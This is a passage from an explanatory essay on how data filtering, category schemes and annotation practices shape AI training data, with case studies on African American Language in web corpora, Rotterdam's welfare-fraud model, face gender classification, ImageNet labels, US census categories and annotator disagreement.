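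**Quality filters** usually come last. An early kind, used for GPT-3, compared each web page with text the developers considered good, such as Wikipedia, books and pages recommended by Reddit users. In 2022, Gururangan and colleagues tested this kind of filter on American school newspapers and found that it favoured those from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Many developers now ask a large language model to rate a sample of pages for educational value, then train a small classifier to predict its ratings.

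Filtering is now harder for outsiders to check. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, read 55 technical reports on English language models and found that most developers of recent models do not release their filtering scripts. Dodge and colleagues could study C4 because versions with and without the blocklist were public. Researchers today mostly have to test public filters and assume that private ones are similar.

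### African American Language in twelve collections

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test of how these stages treat a dialect, in this case African American Language. This variety of English has its own grammatical rules. Many but not all African Americans use it, as do some other people. A speaker may say "he at home" where Wikipedia would use "he is at home". Deas and colleagues call the Wikipedia variety White Mainstream English.

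Researchers searched 12 public text collections for African American Language, using an existing classifier built from tweets. It made up about 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered, and 0.007% in the original RedPajama. As a baseline, they also measured FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only pages that a classifier rates as educational, and found a share of 0.0009%, or nine documents in a million.

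Comparing a collection before and after filtering is more informative than comparing these shares with the make-up of the US population, as Deas and colleagues do. The population comparison proves little, because many people who speak African American Language at home would not write a web page in it. In FineWeb, the share was 0.03%, and selecting documents for educational value to create FineWeb-Edu cut it roughly thirtyfold. The C4 blocklist cut the whole collection by about 8%, from 395 million documents to 365 million, but it cut the documents that the classifier marked as African American Language by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604.

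These figures depend on the classifier, which made many mistakes. Three native speakers with training in linguistics judged 1,054 of the texts it picked from C4. The classifier was least accurate on the texts it scored highest. The annotators found features of the dialect in 44.7% of texts given a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the wrong picks were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil Wayne. The true share of African American Language could therefore be well under half the reported one, unless the classifier also missed a lot of genuine text, which the annotators did not check.

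The same mistakes make the blocklist's 37% less certain, because explicit lyrics may account for some of it. A separate program that looks for grammatical features gives some support, since every feature it counted became rarer after the blocklist ran. Leaving out "is", as in "he at home", had been the most frequent feature but became much less common.

Much of what survives filtering gives a distorted picture of the dialect. The annotators thought that 51% of the texts in filtered C4 with features of the dialect were probably not written by a native speaker. Most of those did not look as if a person had written them. Others were social media posts in which companies imitated the style, including one where a company told readers to "ball out" by clicking a link. About 12% of the documents the classifier picked out shared wording with hip hop lyrics. Lyrics are a real part of Black culture,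 but a model that learns the dialect from them may learn little about how people use it to describe a symptom or ask about a bill.

The annotators also judged whether each text reinforced stereotypes and whether it was appropriate for a language model to produce. They judged 24.5% of the texts left after filtering to be stereotyped and 28.9% to be inappropriate. But they agreed on stereotyping no more often than chance would produce, with a score of −0.021 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The score was 0.188 for appropriateness and 0.619 for whether a native speaker had written the text. The finding that much of the text is inauthentic is therefore fairly solid, but the 24.5% mostly reflects the choice of three annotators. Deas and colleagues had expected these personal views to differ, and see that as a reason to involve more speakers of the dialect.

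Deas and colleagues ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on equal numbers of documents in each variety. Thirteen gave White Mainstream English higher scores on average. Two of the other three used Wikipedia as their model of good writing, which counts against blaming the whole problem on Wikipedia.

The experiment shows the direction of most filters' bias but not how much text they would remove, because it compared average scores rather than decisions to keep or drop a page. It also used only texts that the classifier had rated above 0.8, and annotators had found the dialect in fewer than a third of the C4 texts with such ratings. Some filters may therefore have been reacting to lists of rappers rather than to the dialect.

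Deas and colleagues ran a second test with more reliable material, including transcripts of everyday conversation. Eleven of the 16 filters favored the conversations over tweets and song lyrics. Some of the dialect is still removed or distorted, but transcripts of everyday speech are also rare online, so better filters alone would not bring much of it into the data.

### Do educational filters reward style?

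A filter meant to keep educational pages may reject a page because it teaches too little or merely because of its style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tried to separate the two. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia while preserving the information. Three educational classifiers then scored both versions from 0 to 5.

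All three classifiers gave the rewritten versions higher average scores. The average rose from 1.19 to 1.49 with FineWeb-Edu's classifier, and from about 1.2 to 1.6 with the other two. Developers commonly keep pages that score at least 3. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and 7% of the documents reached that score only after the rewrite. With FineWeb-Edu's classifier, the average also rose in each of the 26 subject areas that the researchers checked.

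The problem may come partly from the large model whose ratings the classifiers copy. Three master's students rated each of 100 documents by the same written criteria, and their scores were 0.77 points lower on average than the large model's. But the researchers had chosen documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages.

A higher score is partly deserved when a rewrite also makes a page clearer. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge that the automatic rewriting was imperfect and their exact numbers are approximate. Still, a filter whose decisions on thousands of pages change when their presentation changes is measuring something besides what a reader could learn from them. A retired nurse's forum post on dressing a wound may be more useful than a tidy encyclopaedia entry but would probably score lower.

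The experiment did not involve dialects, so even together with the thirtyfold drop in FineWeb-Edu, it does not show that the filter rejects African American Language for its style. Style may be part of the explanation, but FineWeb-Edu also favours some subjects over others, and much of what the dialect classifier picks up is lyrics and celebrity names, which few people would call educational.

### Filters that remove mentions of a group

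Filters can also remove text about a group, whoever wrote it. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven filters on samples of English pages from Common Crawl, using a database to identify the gender and origin of the people named. C4's blocklist, which consists mostly of sexual words, removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. For people from formerly colonised countries and related minorities, it removed 3% of mentions of women and 1.6% of those of men. Among mentions of Western women, this blocklist and the other harm filters most often removed those of pornographic actors.

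Quality filters had the opposite effect. One filter, trained to prefer pages that Reddit users had recommended, removed 44.6% of mentions of Western men and 33.1% of mentions of Western women. It also kept 69.3% of the sentences that other filters had flagged as harmful, which suggests that filtering for good writing is a poor way to remove abuse.

A larger audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026), tested four filters for training data and three guardrails, which are models that screen what users type into a chatbot and what it replies. For each group, the table gives the percentage of sentences mentioning it that each system flagged.

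| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Hatebase (list of slurs) | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Dolma (toxicity classifier) | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| HateBERT (toxicity classifier) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama Guard (guardrail) | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
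| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

The large gaps come from one blocklist and the three guardrails. The other filters flag the groups at much more similar rates, and the list of slurs flags transgender people slightly less often than others. So the audit's summary that marginalised groups are over-flagged "across systems" is too broad.

The percentages cover only the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. They show which filters flag such sentences, but they don't measure how often filtering removes an ordinary mention of a transgender person. In the earlier study, which started from unselected mentions, the same blocklist removed only a few per cent.

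The most extreme result, for sentences mentioning Central Americans, needs the same caution. The blocklist flagged 99.3% of these sentences, Llama Guard 95.9% and Dolma 8.1%. A cluster of similar pages, such as sexual advertisements, could produce figures like these, which would then be weak evidence of how filters treat ordinary writing on Central America.

Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove them. They would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged and 91.3% of those that a guardrail had flagged. Dolma, for example, had flagged a sentence about how people examine the inside of a wart. Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so these figures are not general error rates, and two students cannot represent everyone with a stake in the answer. The students' reasons also conflicted.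 They marked some advertisements for sex work for removal because the advertisements treated women as goods, but wanted to keep others so that sex workers would remain visible.

The audit's term for its finding is "epistemic erasure", but removing a sentence about someone is different from removing what they have to say. A sentence that mentions a transgender woman may be her own account of seeing a doctor, or it may be a stranger's insult. Only the loss of her account clearly limits her part in producing knowledge, although losing other accurate writing about her can leave a model without information about her life. The students kept only 16 sentences on the grounds that they were first-person testimony. An audit that separated people's own accounts from other text would be a better test of epistemic exclusion.

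### What filtering buys

Developers filter mainly because it makes better models for the same money. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on English and 20 other languages. They trained some on text that had passed only simple rules, and others on the tenth that a quality classifier scored highest. With the best classifier, the average score on nine tests rose from 38.5% to 41.4%. With a larger model, the researchers changed the data only in the last stage of training, and the score rose from 52.9% to 53.4%.

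The selection did not obviously reduce the models' regional knowledge, and scores on INCLUDE, a test of such knowledge, also rose slightly. The researchers also checked for cultural bias, with detailed results for Chinese, Japanese, French and Portuguese or for countries where people speak them. These checks compared one quality classifier with another, so they cannot show what models lose when a classifier is used at all. Those four languages also have far more text online than most.

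Experiments by Mohri and colleagues suggest that the need for filters may be temporary. Small models did better on filtered text, but large models that trained for long enough did best on unfiltered text. The large models even gained from pages whose words the researchers had shuffled. For the whole of Common Crawl, however, the researchers estimate that unfiltered training would start to outperform filtered training only at about 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. They also judged the models by how well they predicted English text from three fairly clean collections, so unfiltered training may not serve speakers of Louisiana Creole equally well.

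Developers also filter data to remove abuse. Stranisci and colleagues cite earlier work in which toxicity filtering made models produce less unsafe text but lowered their test scores somewhat. Native speakers also found fewer inappropriate and stereotyped texts in C4 after blocklist filtering than before. Leaving everything in would therefore expose speakers of African American Language to more of the caricatures that Deas and colleagues describe.

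These benefits justify filtering, but not every loss it causes. The blocklist is the hardest to defend, because it cannot distinguish sex education pages from pornography and still leaves plenty of offensive text behind. The case against educational filters is weaker, as most of what they reject is less useful for teaching a model facts. But developers could keep more dialect with almost no loss of average quality, since even a hundred times as much African American Language would make up only 0.09% of FineWeb-Edu.

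Loosening the filters would mostly bring in more lyrics, imitations and lists of names, so someone who knows the dialect would have to choose the texts. Deas and colleagues want speakers involved for that reason, and warn that gathering more of their language without consent could put their privacy at risk. Some communities prefer to build their own datasets, or not to be recorded at all. A model that can interpret "he at home" can still reply in whatever English the user prefers. Deas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in White Mainstream English.

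## Categories that leave people out

Adding photographs or loosening a filter brings more people into a dataset, but the dataset still describes them using its existing categories. A category scheme is the set of options that a form, database or list of labels offers for describing people and things, and it determines which differences the data can show. A model gives two people with identical records the same output, however different their circumstances are.

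Suppose a benefits office has nowhere to record why a claimant missed an appointment. Of 100 claimants who missed one, 60 were ill and 3 of those had broken a benefit rule, while 40 had no good excuse and 12 of those had broken a rule. A model trained on these records will estimate a 15% risk for everyone who missed an appointment, although the rate is 5% among those who were ill and 30% among the rest. A million more records of the same kind would make the 15% estimate more precise but would not separate the two groups. Separating them requires a new box on the form for the reason, or another column that partly reflects it, such as a count of sick notes.

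The standard study of classification schemes is *Sorting Things Out* (1999), by Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, whose cases include the International Classification of Diseases and the racial register of apartheid South Africa. They argue that every category favours some point of view and silences another. Since this is unavoidable, they ask who is harmed and whether anyone can still see that the categories were chosen. People stop noticing a scheme once they have built forms, budgets and laws on it. In South Africa, officials assigned each person a race, which determined where that person could live and whom they could marry. They sometimes assigned members of one family to different races. Bowker and Star call the strain on people whose lives do not fit their official category "torque".

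Hardalupas's idea of epistemic calcification builds on this work. A system of knowledge that is resilient in Dotson's sense lasts by adapting, whereas a calcified one stays dominant without adapting, because too much else depends on it. Machine learning encourages calcification because developers fix the labels before training, and because a product is easier to sell in many places if it uses a single definition instead of local ones. Existing categories can also mislead. Hardalupas cites work on COVID-19 statistics, where the breakdown by sex led researchers to look for biological causes of unequal infection rates and neglect social ones. The same statistics had no category for transgender or non-binary people.

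### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version. The model turned 315 variables into a score between 0 and 1, and the city investigated the people with the highest scores, about 1,000 a year on average. Some only had to send in documents, while others had home visits in which investigators reportedly searched the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

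Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and its code from the city, which also released the training data by accident. The data covered 12,707 people whom the city had investigated, each labeled as fraud or no fraud. The "fraud" label included honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating, so the model could not learn to distinguish them.

According to WIRED's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), which reports the same investigation, 54 of the variables came from caseworkers' impressions of things such as a claimant's appearance and ability to influence others. Where caseworkers could write a general comment, the system stored a 1 for any comment and a 0 for a blank. A note that someone showed a desire to achieve results therefore had the same effect as a note that they showed none. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that the model would use their notes.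 People with poor Dutch were less likely to have comments in fields such as "attitude", and a blank there slightly raised the score of one profile that Lighthouse Reports tested. Another field held a code for the claimant's language, but half the people had a 0 there, and the city did not know what the 0 meant.

Information about family life entered the model through ordinary administrative records. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) identified the variables related to gender, origin and health from a list that a city alderman published in 2021. The table lists some of them. Importance measures how heavily the model relied on a variable, with age set at 100, but not whether the variable raised or lowered a score.

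| Variable | Importance | Did the city drop it in 2021? |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 100 | No |
| Days since the city imposed a Dutch-language requirement | 15.15 | Yes |
| Days excused from job-seeking for medical reasons | 13.82 | Yes |
| Length of current relationship | 12.44 | No |
| Mother's age when her first child was born | 11.17 | No |
| Number of children | 10.85 | No |
| Sex | 9.90 | Yes |
| Psychological problems that hinder work | 7.33 | Yes |

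The city dropped the sex variable but kept one defined by motherhood, so a new model could probably recover much of the same information.

To find whether characteristics raised or lowered risk scores, Lighthouse Reports changed one or more of them for every person in the training data and rescored everyone. It counted the top tenth of scores as high risk. People were 2.22 times as likely to be high risk with poor Dutch as with good Dutch. When Lighthouse Reports made everyone a migrant mother, more than 26% were high risk, over five times the share when it made everyone a single Dutch man. Parents were about twice as likely as other people to be high risk, but giving everyone one child raised the share only by a factor of 1.09, so most of the gap came from things that go with being a parent, such as past relationships. The result for gender is less secure than the headlines suggested. Women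 were 1.25 times as likely as men to be high risk, but in artificial data that imitated the real records, men scored slightly worse until the researchers held everything else equal.

None of this shows that the model was wrong about any group, because the city withheld the fraud labels and Lighthouse Reports could not check whether people with high scores had broken the rules more often. There are other reasons to distrust the scores. Being young raised a person's score more than anything else, yet the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. The city's evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than picking people at random. Random checks found a breach, intentional or not, in about 21% of cases, so if accuracy meant the share of selected people with a breach, the model's figure would be roughly 32%. That is better than the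 "random guessing" one outside expert saw in the results, but still weak grounds for a home visit.

van Schie and colleagues argue that a careful reader of the variables could have seen the trouble before launch. Lighthouse Reports needed a trained model to run its tests, whereas reading needs only the list and some knowledge of the history. The history they have in mind includes publicly funded Dutch research of the 1970s, which linked Surinamese and Antillean family life with single motherhood and reliance on welfare. Decades later, a fraud model was counting children, partners and language courses. Its list also had obvious gaps. It said almost nothing about how much benefit a person had received or whether they were entitled to it. Yet it did record illness, which can be a perfectly good reason for not working. A claimant who explained why they could not work might thereby have supplied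 material for suspicion.

The argument has the benefit of hindsight because it came after the 2023 investigation. Its description of the model's suspect, a migrant woman who had several children early, also relies partly on importance figures, which cannot show whether a trait raises or lowers suspicion. The resemblance to older prejudices doesn't prove that those prejudices shaped the list of variables, because the developers seem to have used nearly everything in the files, including whether a person played sports.

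Even so, the method has been partly tested in Rotterdam. In 2021 the city's audit office identified fluency in Dutch as a likely source of discrimination among the model's variables, two years before anyone outside the city ran the model. The city accepted every recommendation in the office's report, *gekleurde technologie* (2021). But the city's developers had been reading the list all along, and Rotterdam changed its selection of variables four times before it suspended the model in 2021. According to a government answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the city said that it critically examined whether its variables were discriminatory, though the auditors wanted better records of those checks. Van Schie and colleagues' explanation is that officials find it hard to notice assumptions that are normal in their own field. If they are right, the categories need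 readers from outside the department, preferably including people who live on benefits.

### Gender in face analysis, and ImageNet's people

The companies that *Gender Shades* tested reduced their errors on darker-skinned women, but their systems still sorted everyone into male or female, so the improvements didn't help people who are neither. In *How Computers See Gender* (2019), Morgan Klaus Scheuerman, Jacob Paul and Jed Brubaker tested commercial services on Instagram photographs with gender hashtags. The services classified cisgender women and men correctly about 98% of the time. They classified transgender men as women in up to 38% of cases, and misclassified every non-binary person because male and female were the only available labels.

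Google removed gender labels from its image-recognition service in 2020, saying that a person's appearance does not reveal their gender. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the gender feature of its face service. Neither company added a third gender category, which seems correct, because the program would still infer from a face something that only the person can report.

ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs released from 2009 onwards, had too many categories for people. Its makers took 2,832 of them from WordNet, a database of English words. Some were slurs. Others, such as "hypocrite", named things that no photograph can show, but online workers still had to match pictures to them. In 2019 the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen publicised the problem with a website that applied these labels to visitors' selfies. Kaiyu Yang and colleagues,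 including some of ImageNet's creators, then reviewed the categories in *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2020). They judged 1,593 of them offensive or sensitive and removed them, along with about 600,000 images. Raters found only 158 of the remaining 1,239 easy to picture.

These cases suggest that categories are less fixed than the word "calcification" implies. Once critics had embarrassed them, companies and researchers deleted the categories fairly quickly. But ImageNet's labels had been in place for a decade by then, and deleting them from the official version did not remove them from the copies that other laboratories had already downloaded.

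### Would more categories help?

When a scheme has no place for someone, the natural response is to add a category, and sometimes this is plainly right. American federal forms long counted people of Middle Eastern or North African origin as White, and asked about Hispanic origin separately from race. Many people in both groups ticked "some other race", which gave researchers very little information. The Office of Management and Budget's *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024) merged the two questions, allowed several answers, and gave Middle Eastern and North African people their own category.

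A new category can also expose the people in it. The Dutch tax authority kept a fraud database that, according to van Schie and colleagues, recorded "non-western appearance", nationality and donations to mosques. Recording these details made minorities more visible, and the authority wrongly accused 26,000 people of fraud. Bowker and Star found a milder version of the same problem among American nurses, who classified their work in detail so that hospitals would recognise it, but also made it easier to monitor.

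Small categories also give unreliable figures. If a model makes mistakes about 2 of the 20 non-binary people in a test set, the observed error rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anything from 3% to 30%. With 200 mistakes in 2,000 cases, the plausible range narrows to 9% to 11%. Misread questions can also distort small categories. If 5 in every 1,000 people belong to a group, and 3 in every 1,000 of everyone else tick its box by accident, more than a third of the people recorded in the group don't belong to it. Something like this may have happened in the 2021 census of England and Wales, which asked whether people's gender identity matched their sex registered at birth. The Office for National Statistics later downgraded the status of the results because some people with limited English appeared to have misread the question.

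Some people object to the classification scheme itself and do not want a better category within it. Hardalupas discusses research by Os Keyes on software for diagnosing autism, whose developers describe autistic people as socially abnormal and lacking understanding of themselves and others. Splitting the diagnosis into finer types would leave that description in place. Autistic people who reject that description are objecting to the whole framework, which makes this a third-order exclusion in Dotson's sense.

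Yet nobody can measure unequal treatment without dividing people into groups. Buolamwini and Gebru could expose the errors on darker-skinned women only because they had sorted the photographs by skin type and by a binary gender category that they knew to be crude. Rotterdam's model had no variable for ethnicity, so Lighthouse Reports had to use language as a rough substitute. An institution can reduce the conflict by asking people to describe themselves, keeping the answers out of the model, and using them only to check its results. The Office of Management and Budget's 2024 *Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* similarly forbids agencies to use its categories, which it calls "socio-political constructs", to decide who is eligible for a federal programme. These limits work only if institutions keep to them, and a later government can change the rules.

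### American official categories in 2025 and 2026

The United States government has slowly revised its race and ethnicity categories. The Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) traces the present system to 1977, when mixed-race people were to be placed in the category that best matched how their community saw them. The 1997 revision made self-description the preferred method. The 2024 revision followed years of testing and gave agencies until 2029 to comply. The Census Bureau (2024) wrote at the time that many of the changes were consistent with its findings over the past decade.

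The second Trump administration has reversed much of this. In January 2025 the president signed an executive order that defined sex as male or female and told agencies not to ask for gender identity on their forms. The administration then twice postponed the deadline for agencies' plans on race and ethnicity, which now falls in March 2027. In May 2026 the Census Bureau said its large yearly household survey would use the 1997 categories in 2027, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026). A consultant who had helped draft the new standards thought the bureau was ready to use them and blamed politics for the reversal, which would mean that the difficulty of changing established systems was not the obstacle.

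In September 2026 the administration went further and proposed dropping race and ethnicity from the 2030 census. Every census since 1790 has covered race in some form. The plan would also ban a question on sexual orientation, which the census has never asked about directly. It was still a proposal in early December. Congress has the final say over the census, and a new president could reverse the plan in 2029, according to NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026).

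The administration argues in the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) that the only constitutional purpose of a census is to share out seats in the House of Representatives, so the count should be "colorblind" and leave out "immaterial personal characteristics, such as race". The Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by the administration's budget director, objects to the categories themselves, arguing that officials cannot set racial targets or draw racial voting districts without first sorting citizens by race, and that finer categories produce more grievances. On gender identity, the executive order holds that sex is an unchangeable biological fact and that blurring it harms women.

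Opponents answer that the country uses these figures for far more than allocating seats. MALDEF (2026), a Latino civil rights organisation, says it depends on census data to investigate and win voting rights cases. Brookings' *The Trump administration wants to eliminate census questions on race* (2026) argues that Native Americans would lose rights protections and funding. Under Democratic presidents, the Justice Department said it needed statistics on sexual orientation and gender identity to help protect people from discrimination.

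The administration is right that dividing up seats requires only a count of people, but that does not make race irrelevant to the government's other uses of the count, including enforcing laws against discrimination. Whether a state should classify its citizens by race at all is a harder question, and better statistics cannot settle it. But if the government stops asking about race, landlords and employers can still treat people differently because of it, and the people affected would find that harder to prove.

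Some figures would survive, since the yearly survey is still due to ask about race in 2027. But results from a sample need to be checked against a full count. *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap* (Grossi, 2026) summarises the sociologist Paul Starr's warning that most government and private surveys would lose that benchmark, and that rates of birth, death and disease by race would become less reliable. Starr also points to a separate proposal to stop collecting employers' figures on the race and sex of about 50 million workers. A company checking whether its hiring software rejected one group too often could still ask applicants which groups they belong to, but it would have much less data to compare their answers with.

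## Labels: whose judgement becomes the right answer

Once a dataset has categories, someone has to decide which one each example belongs in. Sometimes the decision is already on file, as with Rotterdam's fraud labels. Otherwise developers usually pay annotators to label each example. Almost everyone agrees on whether a photograph shows a cat, but people disagree much more about whether a remark is offensive or a chatbot's reply is safe. Most developers still want a single label, because a standard classifier learns one answer per example, and its test score depends on how often it reproduces that answer.

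### From several opinions to one label

Developers often recruit annotators through online platforms. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on annotation from seven conferences. It describes a system that selects annotators for speed, past accuracy and agreement with others, and seldom for knowledge of the people a text is about. It also cites an estimate that about 60% of potential annotators in emerging economies have only a smartphone, on which most annotation tasks are unusable. As a result, someone who would recognise a local insult may never see the task.

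The developers also write guidelines that define terms such as "harmful" and give examples. If the guidelines list slurs but not coded insults, an annotator who recognises a coded insult has to choose between following the instructions and reporting what they know.

Next, the developers measure how far the annotators agree, usually with a score that corrects for chance agreement, like the one Deas and colleagues used. A low score can be a sign of confusing instructions or careless work. But developers can also raise the score by dropping the annotators who dissent most, whatever their reasons.

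Finally, the developers merge the answers, most simply by majority vote. Most projects collect only three to five answers per example. If the published dataset keeps only the winning answer, a 3–2 split looks the same as a unanimous vote.

### Five annotators and one remark

Suppose 10% of annotators belong to the group that a remark targets. Of that group, 80% would call the remark harmful, compared with 30% of everyone else. A randomly chosen annotator then has a 35% chance of calling it harmful (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3). With five annotators, the remark gets the label "harmful" if at least three of them choose it.

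| Who the five annotators are | Chance that a majority says "harmful" |
|---|---|
| Nobody from the targeted group | 16% |
| Five people drawn at random from the pool | 24% |
| Exactly one person from the group | 30% |
| Five people from the group | 94% |

About 59% of random panels include nobody from the group. Guaranteeing one seat helps only a little, because that person still needs two others to agree. Hiring more people from the same pool makes the minority view less likely to prevail, because a larger panel's vote is more likely to match what most of the pool thinks. With 101 annotators, a majority would call the remark harmful less than 1% of the time.

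The same thing happens with agreement scores. Two annotators chosen at random from this pool give the same answer about this remark 54.5% of the time. If the project dropped every annotator in the targeted group, agreement would rise to 58%, which a manager might take for an improvement in quality.

Developers could publish the share of annotators who found the remark harmful, 35%, instead of the winning label. That would show that annotators disagreed, but not which groups the disagreement came from, since a remark that 35% of every group found harmful would get the same figure. To tell the two remarks apart, developers would have to record who gave each answer.

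The example does not show which answer is correct. The targeted group may recognise an allusion that everyone else misses, or its members may mistake a quotation for an attack. For some tasks, judgements can be checked against outside evidence. Munir and colleagues cite a study in which experts overestimated how well people with intellectual disabilities would understand simplified texts, and such estimates can be checked by testing the readers' comprehension. For "harmful", whose judgement should count most depends largely on what the label is supposed to mean. If it means that the remark would hurt the people it targets, their reactions are direct evidence, but if it means that the remark breaks a platform's rules, knowing the rules matters more.

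### Dialect, race and belief

The best-known evidence of bias in such labels concerns African American Language. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), who call it African American English, examined two sets of labelled tweets in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. In one set, of 24,783 tweets, those whose words more strongly suggested the dialect were more likely to be labelled "offensive" (a correlation of 0.42, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). In the other, of about 100,000 tweets, the correlation with the label "abusive" was 0.35.

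A model trained on the smaller set made the problem worse. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, it flagged 46.3% of those in the dialect as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English more typical of white users. Yet measured against the annotators' labels, it was more accurate on the dialect tweets, at 94.3% compared with 87.5%. These figures are possible only if annotators had labelled at least 87% of the dialect tweets offensive, so a model that overused the label still usually matched theirs.

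The correlations alone cannot show that the annotators were wrong. The smaller dataset began with a search for terms from a hate speech database, so it may contain unusually hostile tweets. Sap and colleagues assumed that neither dialect is more toxic on average, and said that testing this would require a deep understanding of each community's norms.

Their experiment gives more direct evidence about annotators. They collected five answers for each of 1,351 tweets under each of three sets of instructions. With ordinary instructions, annotators judged that a tweet in the dialect could offend someone in 42.5% of their answers. Adding a few lines to identify the dialect lowered this to 33.1%, and adding a few lines asking annotators to consider the author's likely race lowered it to 30.1%. Some annotators may have corrected a misunderstanding, while others may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

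About three quarters of those annotators were White, but hiring more Black annotators might not solve the problem. For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and then answer questions about their beliefs. White and Black annotators did not differ detectably in how offensive they found the posts in African American Language.

Beliefs mattered much more for posts that expressed prejudice against Black people. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, which covers denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities, rated these posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51) and less racist (−0.57). Belief therefore corresponds to between a quarter and a third of the variation in ratings (the square of each correlation). Black annotators rated the posts slightly more offensive than White annotators did, 3.85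 against 3.59 out of 5, a gap of 0.3 standard deviations that corresponds to only about 1% of the variation.

The link between annotators' beliefs and their labels is partly built into the choice of posts. One post says that racism against Black people isn't a big deal, and a person who agrees is unlikely to call it racist. The result still matters for recruitment, because a project could balance its annotators by race and get very different labels depending on what the people it happened to hire believed.

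### A hundred raters per conversation

A panel of three to five people is too small to show how groups differ. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) therefore had 123 Americans rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Raters answered 16 questions on topics including harm, bias and misinformation, and a "yes" to any of them counted as a rating of "unsafe".

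The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. Such filtering can exclude people who sincerely disagree, but here the removed raters did not come mainly from one minority. The researchers removed 6 of 29 Black raters, 5 of 30 White raters, 5 of 26 Asian raters, 3 of 16 multiracial raters and none of the 22 Latino raters.

All 350 conversations also had a label from the company's safety experts, who write guidelines for raters. The experts disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of them. In 30% the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", and in 4% the experts said "safe" and the majority said "unsafe". About a third of the labels therefore depended on whose judgement was used. But in those cases a majority vote would have overruled the experts, who are hardly a marginalised group, so being outvoted is not in itself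 epistemic exclusion.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the same data. A user says they are going to look for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when they return. Of the 25 White raters, 36% called this unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. At those rates, a majority vote would label the exchange unsafe about 25% of the time with a panel of five White raters and about 84% of the time with a panel of five Black raters, which is close to the result in the invented example.

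Homan and colleagues chose that conversation as an illustration, and differences between groups are much smaller on average. They analysed 101,286 ratings by 252 people in the United States and India, covering these 350 conversations and 990 others. With other factors held constant, neither race nor gender alone had a clear effect, but some combinations of the two did. They estimate that East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe, whereas South Asian women were more likely to do so than White raters. The sample had only 24 East Asian raters of any gender, so the estimate for East Asian women needs testing with a larger sample.

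The factors in the statistical model accounted for about 30% of the variation in ratings. The phase of the project in which a rating was collected made the largest difference, so demographics account for only part of that 30%. Allowing race to combine with the other factors raised the share of variation explained only from 28.1% to 29.7%.

*The Consensus Trap* draws a stronger conclusion from the wider literature, that majority voting typically defaults to a Western, White, male perspective. The review reports few sample or effect sizes to support this. It does cite a 2022 study by Gordon and colleagues in which changing the make-up of a simulated jury altered 14% of decisions about toxicity. That would be a lot of decisions on a platform that moderates millions of comments, although 86% stayed the same. The review also cites a study that reports disagreement of up to 71% about hate speech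 from conflict zones, where annotators need local knowledge to understand a post. The effect of choosing different annotators seems to vary greatly with the material.

### How much disagreement is just noise?

Critics of this line of research argue that much disagreement reflects carelessness or ambiguous examples, not different perspectives. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, cite a 2025 study by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. At that rate, two people with the same outlook would also disagree on about a quarter of examples. In the 2019 experiment on tweets, pairs of annotators disagreed 24% to 26% of the time. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that ordinary inconsistency could produce much of the disagreement researchers see.

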